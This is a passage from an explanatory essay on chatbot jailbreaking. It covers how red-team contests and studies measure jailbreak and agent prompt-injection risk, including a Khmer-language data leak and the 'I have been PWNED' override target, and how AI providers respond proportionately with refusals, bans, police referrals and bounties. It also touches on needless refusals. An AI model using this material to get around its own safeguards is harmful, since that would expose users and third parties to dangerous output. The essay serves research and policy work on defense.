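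A red team that tests only in English could also underestimate the risk, because it could easily miss weaknesses that appear in other languages. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), from the Singaporean government agency IMDA, describes a contest in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make simulated apps leak protected data. In one example, an app took a participant over an hour and 58 techniques to beat in English, but leaked the data at the first simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is a single case, and the agency hasn't published its full results yet.

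A laboratory study can include people who would never enter a contest. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to get a language model to write a believable fake news story. The researchers screened volunteers for a range of knowledge, although everyone had used ChatGPT before. Women made up 46% of the group, a far larger share than among Inie and colleagues' interviewees. The researchers divided participants into novices and experts, and let half of each group use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Both novices and experts often succeeded.

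This is some of the best evidence that jailbreaking once required no special skill, but it covers only models that are now at least two and a half years old, and only one task. Valentim and colleagues point out that using a single task may have affected the strategies people chose. Fake news was probably also an easy target, because developers put much more effort into protecting subjects such as biology. We can infer very little from this result about how 92 similar people would do against the filters that now take AISI's experts hours to beat.

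### Artificial goals and prizes

HackAPrompt mostly required entrants to make a model print one fixed sentence, "I have been PWNED", because the sentence is harmless and a computer can check for it. Schulhoff and colleagues argue that people who can force a model to print an arbitrary sentence may also be able to force it to print something toxic. That was a reasonable guess in 2023. But developers don't train models to avoid this sentence, so entrants only had to override an application's instructions, and a modern filter for weapons content wouldn't flag it. Using the results to estimate how easily people can extract dangerous information would probably give too high a figure.

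The fixed sentence also made the contest harder in one way, because the model had to produce the exact words, whereas a criminal could still use a recipe that came with a safety lecture. This lowers the estimate, though probably by less than the lack of trained refusals raises it.

The second HackAPrompt contest set a more realistic goal than the first. Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* announced a $50,000 track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, as part of a contest sponsored by OpenAI. Entrants in this track have to get past the kind of refusal that developers care about. The contest also included a beginners' track, so a single overall success rate would mix very different people and goals.

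Prizes affect what people attack. In the original HackAPrompt, the score for solving a challenge was *d* × (100,000 − *L*), where *d* is the challenge's difficulty, from 1 to 10, and *L* is the prompt's length in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The score doubled if the prompt worked on ChatGPT, and there was a separate $2,000 prize for attacking another model, FlanT5-XXL. Only a tenth of the prompts in the practice area went to GPT-3, the default model, which had fewer defenses than ChatGPT. The organizers had expected people to prefer it.

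The scoring also encouraged work that would be pointless in a real attack. Cutting a prompt from 500 tokens to 400 raised its score by only 0.1%, yet entrants kept shortening their prompts as the deadline approached, presumably because the leading teams had little else to improve. The SaTML contest rewarded attackers for using as few attempts as possible, which may not matter to a criminal who has time for many.

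People try harder at whatever a prize rewards, which raises the estimated risk there and can hide weaknesses elsewhere. Good design can reduce this bias. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and gave each entrant a randomly chosen default model, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. They found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks worked.

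The prize can also be too small to match a real attacker's motive. A thief who could empty thousands of bank accounts would have more reason to persist than somebody competing for $5,000, so the payment contest may understate that risk. For hobbyists, though, a small prize may be more realistic than a large one. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan handed out stickers linking to a side contest with four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed its "mischief-loving judges". These rewards are much closer to what playful users compete for among themselves.

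### Attacking without consequences

Contestants risk less by failing than ordinary users do. The rules of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest from the mobile phone industry's trade association, did not penalize failed attempts, although a high success rate could help an entrant's ranking. On an ordinary account, a provider may notice the failures and ban the user.

Contests overstate the risk from users whom a provider can catch early, because contestants can make many more attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of working. A user whom the provider bans after ten attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding, while a contestant who makes a thousand attempts has about a 99% chance. Contests overstate the risk less for criminals, who can open new accounts or buy access from a reseller.

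Rules can also bias the estimate downward. GSMA disqualifies anyone who tries to find out who owns the model, and Gray Swan bars people who ignore an agent that has started doing things it shouldn't. Entrants have to follow such rules to collect prize money, but criminals can ignore them. Some legitimate testers have less freedom than contestants. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off the researcher's lab after flagging harmful content that the lab's study had to produce.

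Contests also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, because letting thousands of strangers attack real systems, such as a hospital's, would be unsafe. Stand-ins can be easier to attack than the real thing. Dziemian and colleagues based their coding scenarios on records of actual programming work, and attacks on those succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools, where a language model sometimes simulated the environment. The researchers suspect that realism explains part of the gap, perhaps because the coding scenarios looked more like the material in the models' safety training. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, which makes the two rates hard to compare.

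The same contest gave attackers other advantages. They could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, contest attackers couldn't adapt to the agent's reply and try again within the same conversation, as real attackers sometimes can.

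Finally, contestants only need a judge to accept the model's answer; they don't have to use it. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem". A model may answer a question about explosives with instructions that are wrong or completely fictional, so counting every such answer as a success overstates the risk.

An attack that works once may also fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A contestant can score with one success, but a criminal who uses the method for each step of a long project needs it to keep working. One success could still be enough for a thief who gets an agent to send money.

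### What test data leave out

Researchers often test a model with a stored collection of adversarial prompts instead of a live crowd, and the collection reflects the choices of whoever compiled it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the 22 practitioners they interviewed often neglected the context in which people use a chatbot, how conversations develop, and how users differ.

Whether an answer is harmful can depend on context. One practitioner had trouble judging prompts about smoking cannabis because the law where he worked differed from the law at home. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing prompt collections, and usually adopted somebody else's idea of harm with them. These collections can also be less varied than they look. According to one practitioner, a popular one contains more than 100 harmful actions, but most are rewordings of the same few. A model that handles all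 of them well may therefore have been tested on only a small range of harms.

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single requests and replies. Real users can argue, rephrase and slowly change the subject, as in the long exchanges Willison enjoyed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. Tests with single requests therefore tend to underestimate what a persistent user, playful or not, can do.

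The practitioners also tended to imagine a generic adult user and rarely asked whether an answer might be riskier for a child or an elderly person. One team collecting prompts about social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Contests can leave out groups too. CrowdStrike's game was open only to adults, which excluded people like the 16-year-old jailbreaker who spoke to Pero.

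All 22 testers had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one remarked that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Most had no particular criteria for choosing people to rate answers. Some used students or colleagues, and one hired anonymous crowdworkers but worried that they might rush through the job for the money. A careful crowdworker can probably recognize an insult as well as a chemist can, but could easily mistake a nonsensical chemical recipe for a dangerous one, or dismiss a dangerous one as nonsense.

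These interviews are also only a sample. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people who had published collections or papers, and only three of those who agreed to talk worked in industry. Large AI companies may employ a wider range of specialists, but outsiders can't easily check because the companies often keep their work confidential.

### Choosing testers for a purpose

A developer who wants to know how often ordinary users get past a safeguard should study ordinary users, ideally a random sample doing what they normally do, in their own languages, with every filter switched on. The developer should count the people who succeed rather than the attempts, so that a few enthusiasts can't dominate the result.

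An open contest is better suited to studying hobbyists, especially if beginners can join and the rewards are modest. The organizers could also ask entrants why they came and what they would do with a working jailbreak if there were no prize. Hacc-Man already collects some personal details, so adding a question about motives would take little extra work.

Determined attackers are the hardest to imitate. Testers who imitate them need relevant expertise, weeks of time, good tools and permission to try things that would get an ordinary user banned. Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI companies in which vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes work on models without their usual safeguards. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance that recruits universities, researchers and regional experts as outside testers. A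 biologist in such a program may be no better than a hobbyist at finding a jailbreak, but is far better at recognizing whether the answer would help someone make a weapon. A team needs both skills, though they can come from different people.

Some people will reply that a representative sample is unnecessary when the possible harm is severe. If a single success could kill thousands of people, the strongest attacker matters more than the typical one. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI systems, takes a similar view in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It values contests for revealing what "dedicated adversaries can find", which a fixed set of old attacks can't show.

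Dziemian and colleagues' results support this reply. One entrant wrote all 63 versions of an attack that, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that entrant, the overall success rate would hardly have changed, but the organizers might have missed the most widely applicable attack in the contest. Attacks that beat the most robust model also worked unusually well on the other models, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

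For severe harms, then, it makes sense to look for the best attackers instead of a cross-section of the public. But the best of 464 volunteers is unlikely to be the best in the world, so a contest can prove that an attack is possible but can't rule out a stronger one. This reasoning also doesn't apply to harms that build up from many small acts, such as fake sexual images of classmates and colleagues. A developer estimating those harms would learn more from a few thousand ordinary users than from the lawyer in Melbourne.

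## Which responses are proportionate

A provider that notices somebody trying to get past a safeguard can do anything from ignoring them to calling the police. It usually has to choose without knowing the person's motive.

### Four tests

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use four tests to decide whether a restriction on people's rights is proportionate. The same tests suit an AI company's decisions well, even though the company isn't a government. A response should serve a real aim, it should work, no milder response should work as well, and it should do less harm than it prevents.

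Suppose a woman spends an evening getting a chatbot to write an obscene poem about the company's chief executive, and the company bans her. The ban does not protect children, since she is an adult. If the company wants to stop the trick from working, it could patch the chatbot and let her keep her account. Even if only a ban would work, she could lose years of saved conversations and a tool she needs for her job, which would be out of proportion to the harm of a poem.

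Some rough arithmetic helps with the last test. Say that a share *m* of the users a detector flags are malicious, that each of them would do an amount of harm *H*, and that the response prevents a fraction *e* of it. The response also costs each of the other flagged users an amount *C*. It does more good than harm only if *m* × *e* × *H* is greater than (1 − *m*) × *C*, which means that

*H*/*C* > (1 − *m*)/(*m* × *e*).

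In the earlier example of a detector, only 1.8% of the flagged users were malicious. Banning everyone flagged would prevent more harm than it caused only if each malicious user could do about 56 times as much harm as a ban does to a harmless user, even if bans always worked. If half of the malicious users came back with new accounts, each would have to be capable of about 111 times as much harm. A weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily exceed that threshold, but a filthy poem would fall far below it.

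This compares a ban with doing nothing, though. If a week's suspension would prevent almost as much harm while imposing a much smaller burden, the ban still fails the third test.

### From letting it pass to calling the police

The mildest response is to let the attempt pass, which makes sense when the output can't hurt anybody. The next mildest is a refusal without a lecture, which withholds the content and gives the user less to resent, although any refusal may provoke some reactance.

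Ending the chat is slightly more severe. A user who has spent thirty messages steering a story toward forbidden content has to start again, but can do so immediately. A patch barely affects the person who found the trick, but it is mild only if it is precise, because it can otherwise block thousands of people who never knew about the trick.

Slowing an account down works against attacks that need many attempts. If a jailbreak takes 1,000 attempts to find and the provider allows 20 a day, the search takes 50 days. Most people playing for fun would give up long before then. A patient attacker might wait, or open ten accounts and finish in five days.

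A warning shows users that the company has noticed them, and may be enough for someone who didn't realize they were breaking a rule. Suspensions and bans remove access to the service temporarily or permanently. Telling the police is much more serious than any of these, because the company gives private conversations to people who can arrest the user, and can't take them back if it was wrong.

### What AI companies say they do

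Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes an exception for people who jailbreak for fun. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, prohibits users from intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails without prior authorization and lists jailbreaking as an example. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, people who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access.

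Enforcement seems to be milder than these rules. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans people only for "egregious behavior". According to its help pages, trying to bypass a safeguard can lead to a warning, and continued violations can lead to permanent account closure. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists severity and past violations among the factors the company weighs. Motive is not among those listed, but according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the staff who review flagged conversations read them in context, partly because automated systems can miss a person's intent.

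Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or ban them, but its policy doesn't set out which violations lead to which penalty. Under the policy, running into a filter is not in itself a violation. This should reassure a programmer who rephrases a blocked debugging request five times, at least if Anthropic's detectors can distinguish rephrasing from jailbreaking.

Some Claude models have been able to end conversations since August 2025. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) describes this as a last resort for when refusing and changing the subject have repeatedly failed. Claude isn't supposed to end a chat with someone who seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic now also uses the feature to enforce a new rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty to its models. The rule exempts model testing, so someone who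 berates Claude to see how it reacts may not be breaking it. Trying to get forbidden answers that way would still break the rule against jailbreaking.

Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT is getting a similar feature, but for ending chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account over violence. Telling a parent may well be the most effective response for a 16-year-old, though few adults would have to fear it.

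| Response | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a reply | Common, and not a sign of a violation in itself | One of the two usual responses |
| Ending the chat | Last resort after repeated refusals | For apparent fixation on violence |
| Warning | Possible | The other usual response; users can appeal |
| Slowing or limiting | Possible | Possible |
| Suspending | Possible | Possible; users can appeal |
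| Banning | Possible; users can appeal | For egregious or repeated violations; users can appeal |
| Telling the authorities | For child sexual abuse material and imminent risk of abuse to a child | For an imminent and credible risk to other people, among other cases |

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). We can't tell from these figures how many jailbreakers it banned, because the company doesn't break them down by reason. It also bans people for opening accounts in unsupported countries, and many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers or resellers.

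In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. In the next six months, it overturned 42,000 after 398,000 appeals, or nearly 11%. Either it was making more mistakes or it had become more willing to admit them.

Only about 3.5% of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but even a tenth of it would be 120,000 accounts. Anthropic reduces the harm of a ban by letting people with banned consumer accounts log in to export their data.

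### When a ban was not enough

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Staff reviewed it, banned it and decided not to tell the police. Police allege that in February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

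OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government, writing that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The ban also hadn't kept the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

Nothing in the letter suggests that the shooter was jailbreaking, but the case shows how little a ban can do to stop a determined person. It also led OpenAI to change its referral rules for all users. The company no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it makes a referral, and O'Leary wrote that it would report the same account today.

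A looser standard for referrals will catch more people who are dangerous, but also more novelists and teenagers who make grim jokes. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. It doesn't plan to publish its first report on violence prevention until early 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge how many of the referrals were justified.

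### What has worked in online games

Game companies have punished cheats and abusive players for decades, and some have measured the results.

Bans are the standard punishment for cheating. On Steam, the largest store for PC games, the anti-cheat system also permanently marks the public profile of any player it catches. *Branded with a Scarlet 'C'* (Blackburn, Simha and colleagues, 2012) covers more than 12 million Steam players, over 700,000 of whom had this mark. Marked players lost more friends than other players and tended to make their profiles more private. Players with more cheaters among their friends were more likely to start cheating.

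This suggests that public punishment hurts and that some people respond by hiding. If jailbreakers also hid after a wave of bans, companies would find it harder to learn what they were doing. The evidence doesn't prove that cheating is contagious, because people tempted to cheat may choose similar friends.

From 2011, Riot Games ran a more elaborate system, the Tribunal, for *League of Legends*, a team game with a reputation for abuse. Players read the chat logs of people whom others had reported and voted to punish or pardon them. *STFU NOOB!* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) used more than 10 million reports about 1.46 million players to train a program to predict the verdicts. The program did well on cases where the jurors overwhelmingly agreed, so software could have saved them a lot of work. Riot closed the Tribunal in 2014 and later moved to an automated system that could punish players within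 minutes of a game ending.

Explaining punishments in detail seemed to reduce repeat offenses. Riot reported that half of players avoided another punishment for the next three months when it told them only what kind of behavior they had been punished for, and 65% did when it also showed them the chat logs and the verdict. Jeffrey Lin, who led this work, wrote in 2015 that about 92% of abusive players never offended again after a single penalty.

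The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because Lin gave no figure for similar players who went unpunished. Most people have an occasional bad evening, so many of the punished players would have behaved better afterward anyway. The comparison between 50% and 65% is more useful because Riot had punished both groups, although it didn't publish enough detail to show how similar the groups were.

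Some studios have let players they caught cheating keep playing, but only against one another. *Titanfall* did this in 2014. *Fall Guys* had a secret "Cheater Island" in 2020, which its makers closed after a few weeks, partly because there weren't always enough cheaters to start a match. Neither studio published evidence that these separate pools changed anyone's behavior. The idea is still attractive because it protects other players and takes very little away from the cheater.

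Some of the ways games handle abuse and cheating may not carry over to chatbots. A jailbreaker is usually alone with the software, so there is no victim to report them as there is in a game. A jury of users would have to read strangers' private chats, which is roughly what made AI Dungeon's players so angry. A ban may matter less to a chatbot user, who can often open another free account, than to a player who could lose a game they paid for and a character they spent years improving. Separating cheaters from other players contains the harm in a game, but a jailbreaker separated from other users could still share a dangerous recipe.

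Explanations should carry over from games to chatbots better than the other measures. A provider can show a user the message that broke a rule without revealing how its detector works, and the user can then tell whether the provider made a mistake.

### What has worked against young hackers

UK police have tried even milder measures with young people on the edge of cybercrime. Many of these young people started by using "booters", cheap services that knock another person's internet connection offline, and they often did it to win a game.

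From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young men in the UK searched for booter services, which carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts explained that such attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on UK targets with attacks elsewhere, using five years of data from computers set up to record them. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on US targets kept rising.

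The researchers used the same data to judge harsher measures. Highly publicized court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2018 the FBI took down many booters at once and made arrests, and attacks then fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

The advertising result is encouraging because adverts barely inconvenience harmless people. But it comes from one campaign in one country, and something else could have slowed UK attacks during those months. Many people may also have learned something new from the adverts. A jailbreaker who has just read a refusal already knows that the company objects, so a message from the company may have less effect. It might work better if it mentioned a consequence the user hadn't considered, such as who else could use the method.

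Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) tested warnings more rigorously in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*. They set up computers for hackers to break into and randomly chose which ones would display a legal warning. The warning didn't make intruders leave at once or come back less often, but it shortened their visits. A warning might similarly make jailbreakers stop sooner without putting them off altogether.

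Police have also visited people at home. In August 2015 the National Crime Agency arrested six people suspected of using a booter called Lizard Stresser. Officers visited about 50 other addresses linked to people who had registered with the site but weren't thought to have attacked anyone. A visit is frightening and personal, and it lets an officer talk to the parents and suggest legal ways to use the same skills. It is also expensive, and its effects are not as well evidenced as those of adverts. Visiting someone because they got a chatbot to write a rude poem would fail all four tests.

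### Giving play somewhere to go

A provider can also make jailbreaking less attractive, or move it to where it does no harm.

Bounties pay people to report jailbreaks. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of certain biology safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic had a bounty arrangement with HackerOne for Fable 5. Such programs attract skilled people and keep dangerous methods private. But they pay only for rare, serious discoveries, so a student who gets a chatbot to swear earns nothing. Secrecy also removes the audience that gives a successful jailbreak its value as gaming capital. Companies could partly fix this by publicly naming successful testers and letting them describe their methods once they no longer work.

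Public arenas such as Gray Swan's give jailbreakers an audience, along with leaderboards, prizes and targets they are allowed to break. These arenas were still growing in late 2026. They seem likely both to draw people away from jailbreaking ordinary chatbots and to train newcomers who then do it, but nobody has measured either effect.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for people who test a model without an invitation. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. To keep out impostors, the company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer an independent appeal after a suspension. More than 300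 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a different group of colleagues, also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a center that would pass reports on to every affected company. The center would be useful for jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on competing chatbots too.

Progress has been patchy. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, though it is less clear whether this covers testing a chatbot for bias. In October 2024, the US government declined to create a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. Anthropic's current policy allows security research on other people's systems with the owner's permission, but still forbids jailbreaking Claude without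 prior authorization, even though Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect researchers who lack it.

Vetted access is more developed. Anthropic lets professionals apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A biologist who can get honest answers this way has little reason to jailbreak, and a provider that serves most biologists through such a program can be stricter with everyone else. These programs do very little for hobbyists, who may have no employer to vouch for them. Bad vetting can also make things worse, as happened with Anthropic's 50,000 contractors who had unfiltered access.

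Adult settings should help people who want fiction that a provider restricts to protect minors. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT that December, but OpenAI missed the date. The company now estimates users' ages from their behavior, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through a company called Persona. Anthropic forbids erotic chats for users of any age.

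An adult setting also can't cover everything. OpenAI is reducing the detail that ChatGPT gives about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This will frustrate some historians, but it means OpenAI doesn't have to judge which users are historians.

Reducing needless refusals would help the most people, including many who have never heard of jailbreaking. It can take a lot of work, as it did when Anthropic spent weeks on Fable 5's biology filter. A provider that relaxed its restrictions on harmless requests should also find its logs easier to interpret, because fewer of the remaining jailbreak attempts would come from people who only wanted an answer.

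### The case for strictness and the case for leniency

People who favor strict enforcement argue that an exemption for play protects anyone who claims to be playing. Attackers have already posed as contestants in hacking games to get help. Tolerance also encourages people to share their methods, and when a jailbreaker with a large following never gets banned, others learn that they have little to fear.

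Those who favor leniency answer that harsh enforcement punishes curiosity and drives testers to anonymous accounts or open-weight models, so the provider loses free warnings about its flaws. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* takes a position between the two. Grosse and Ebert think their survey shows a need to defend against jailbreaks, but they question whether jailbreaking is only a security problem, given most people's reasons for doing it.

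People who favor strict enforcement tend to overestimate how well bans work. A ban does the most harm to someone whose only account is in their real name and holds years of saved work, while a criminal with a stolen credit card loses perhaps ten minutes opening another. Banning everyone who tries a jailbreak would therefore fall hardest on the people who are easiest to deter, many of whom would have stopped after a warning.

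People who favor leniency may overestimate the value of free warnings from users, because a provider can often see a jailbreak in its own logs whether or not the user reports it. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5, partly to study and fix jailbreaks. This reduces the privacy of every customer, including those who have never tried to jailbreak anything. The logs also don't help once a tester has moved to a competitor or to a model on their own computer. Nobody seems to have compared how many useful reports a company received before and after a crackdown, so any estimate of how many are lost is a guess.

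Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate trying a jailbreak from publishing one. The argument about spreading methods is a reason to act against people who post a working method for getting dangerous information, but a poor reason to ban somebody who is trying to make a chatbot swear. The argument about curiosity is a good reason to tolerate attempts, but not publication.

### A rule that asks about motive last

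A provider could build this into a rule by considering first how much harm the output could do, then how long the person kept trying, then whether they published the method, and finally their motive, since that is the easiest of the four to fake.

Three invented users show how the rule would work. Nadia takes forty messages to get a chatbot to insult its maker in verse, then posts the prompt. Owen has heard that nobody can beat the same chatbot's biology filter, so he spends two weeks looking for a universal jailbreak and tells no one. Craig asks where a particular woman now lives. When the chatbot refuses, he says he wants to send her flowers. It refuses again, and he gives up.

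| | Possible harm | Persistence | Publication | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Trivial | One evening | Yes | Let it pass |
| Owen | Catastrophic | Two weeks | No | Suspend the account, have a person review it and point him to a bounty |
| Craig | Serious, for one person | Two messages | No | Refuse, and perhaps warn him |

The rule handles Nadia's case well. Her persistence and her post don't matter because the first answer was "trivial". A provider that multiplied the three factors instead of adding them would reach the same result.

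Owen has grounds to complain, because he loses his account for a while even though he never meant to hurt anybody. But to the provider he looks exactly like a patient attacker, and a wrong guess could do enormous harm. A suspension with human review passes the third test better than a ban, and the review should be quick because Owen may need the account for his job on Monday. An invitation to a bounty program also gives him a use for his talent.

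Craig could be a florist's customer or a stalker. If he is a stalker, he is by far the most dangerous of the three to a specific person, yet he is treated more leniently than Owen. If he had written that the woman would be sorry, the provider could treat the threat as evidence of serious harm and escalate at once. The response would then depend indirectly on motive, which seems right when someone states it. This doesn't help with a stalker who keeps quiet, and any rule harsh enough to catch him would also punish people who only want to send flowers.

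The rule also depends on people agreeing about severity, and they often don't. The US government restricted the whole Fable 5 model over one narrow jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. After access returned, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* quoted Anthropic as saying that the industry needs "a consistent way to assess and fix" jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity score and a shared playbook for responding. The score would rate jailbreaks rather than the people who find them, so each company would still have to decide what to do about Owen.

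Owen's case gets harder if he succeeds. Suppose he reports the jailbreak privately, hears nothing for three months and then publishes it to force the company to act. Under the rule, publishing counts against him, although he did everything a responsible tester should. Software researchers deal with this by setting a deadline, often 90 days, after which they feel free to publish. A deadline works less well if the company can't fix the flaw, which Pliny says is usually the case with jailbreaks. Owen could then publish proof that the jailbreak works without revealing the prompt, and the provider should treat him as a tester.
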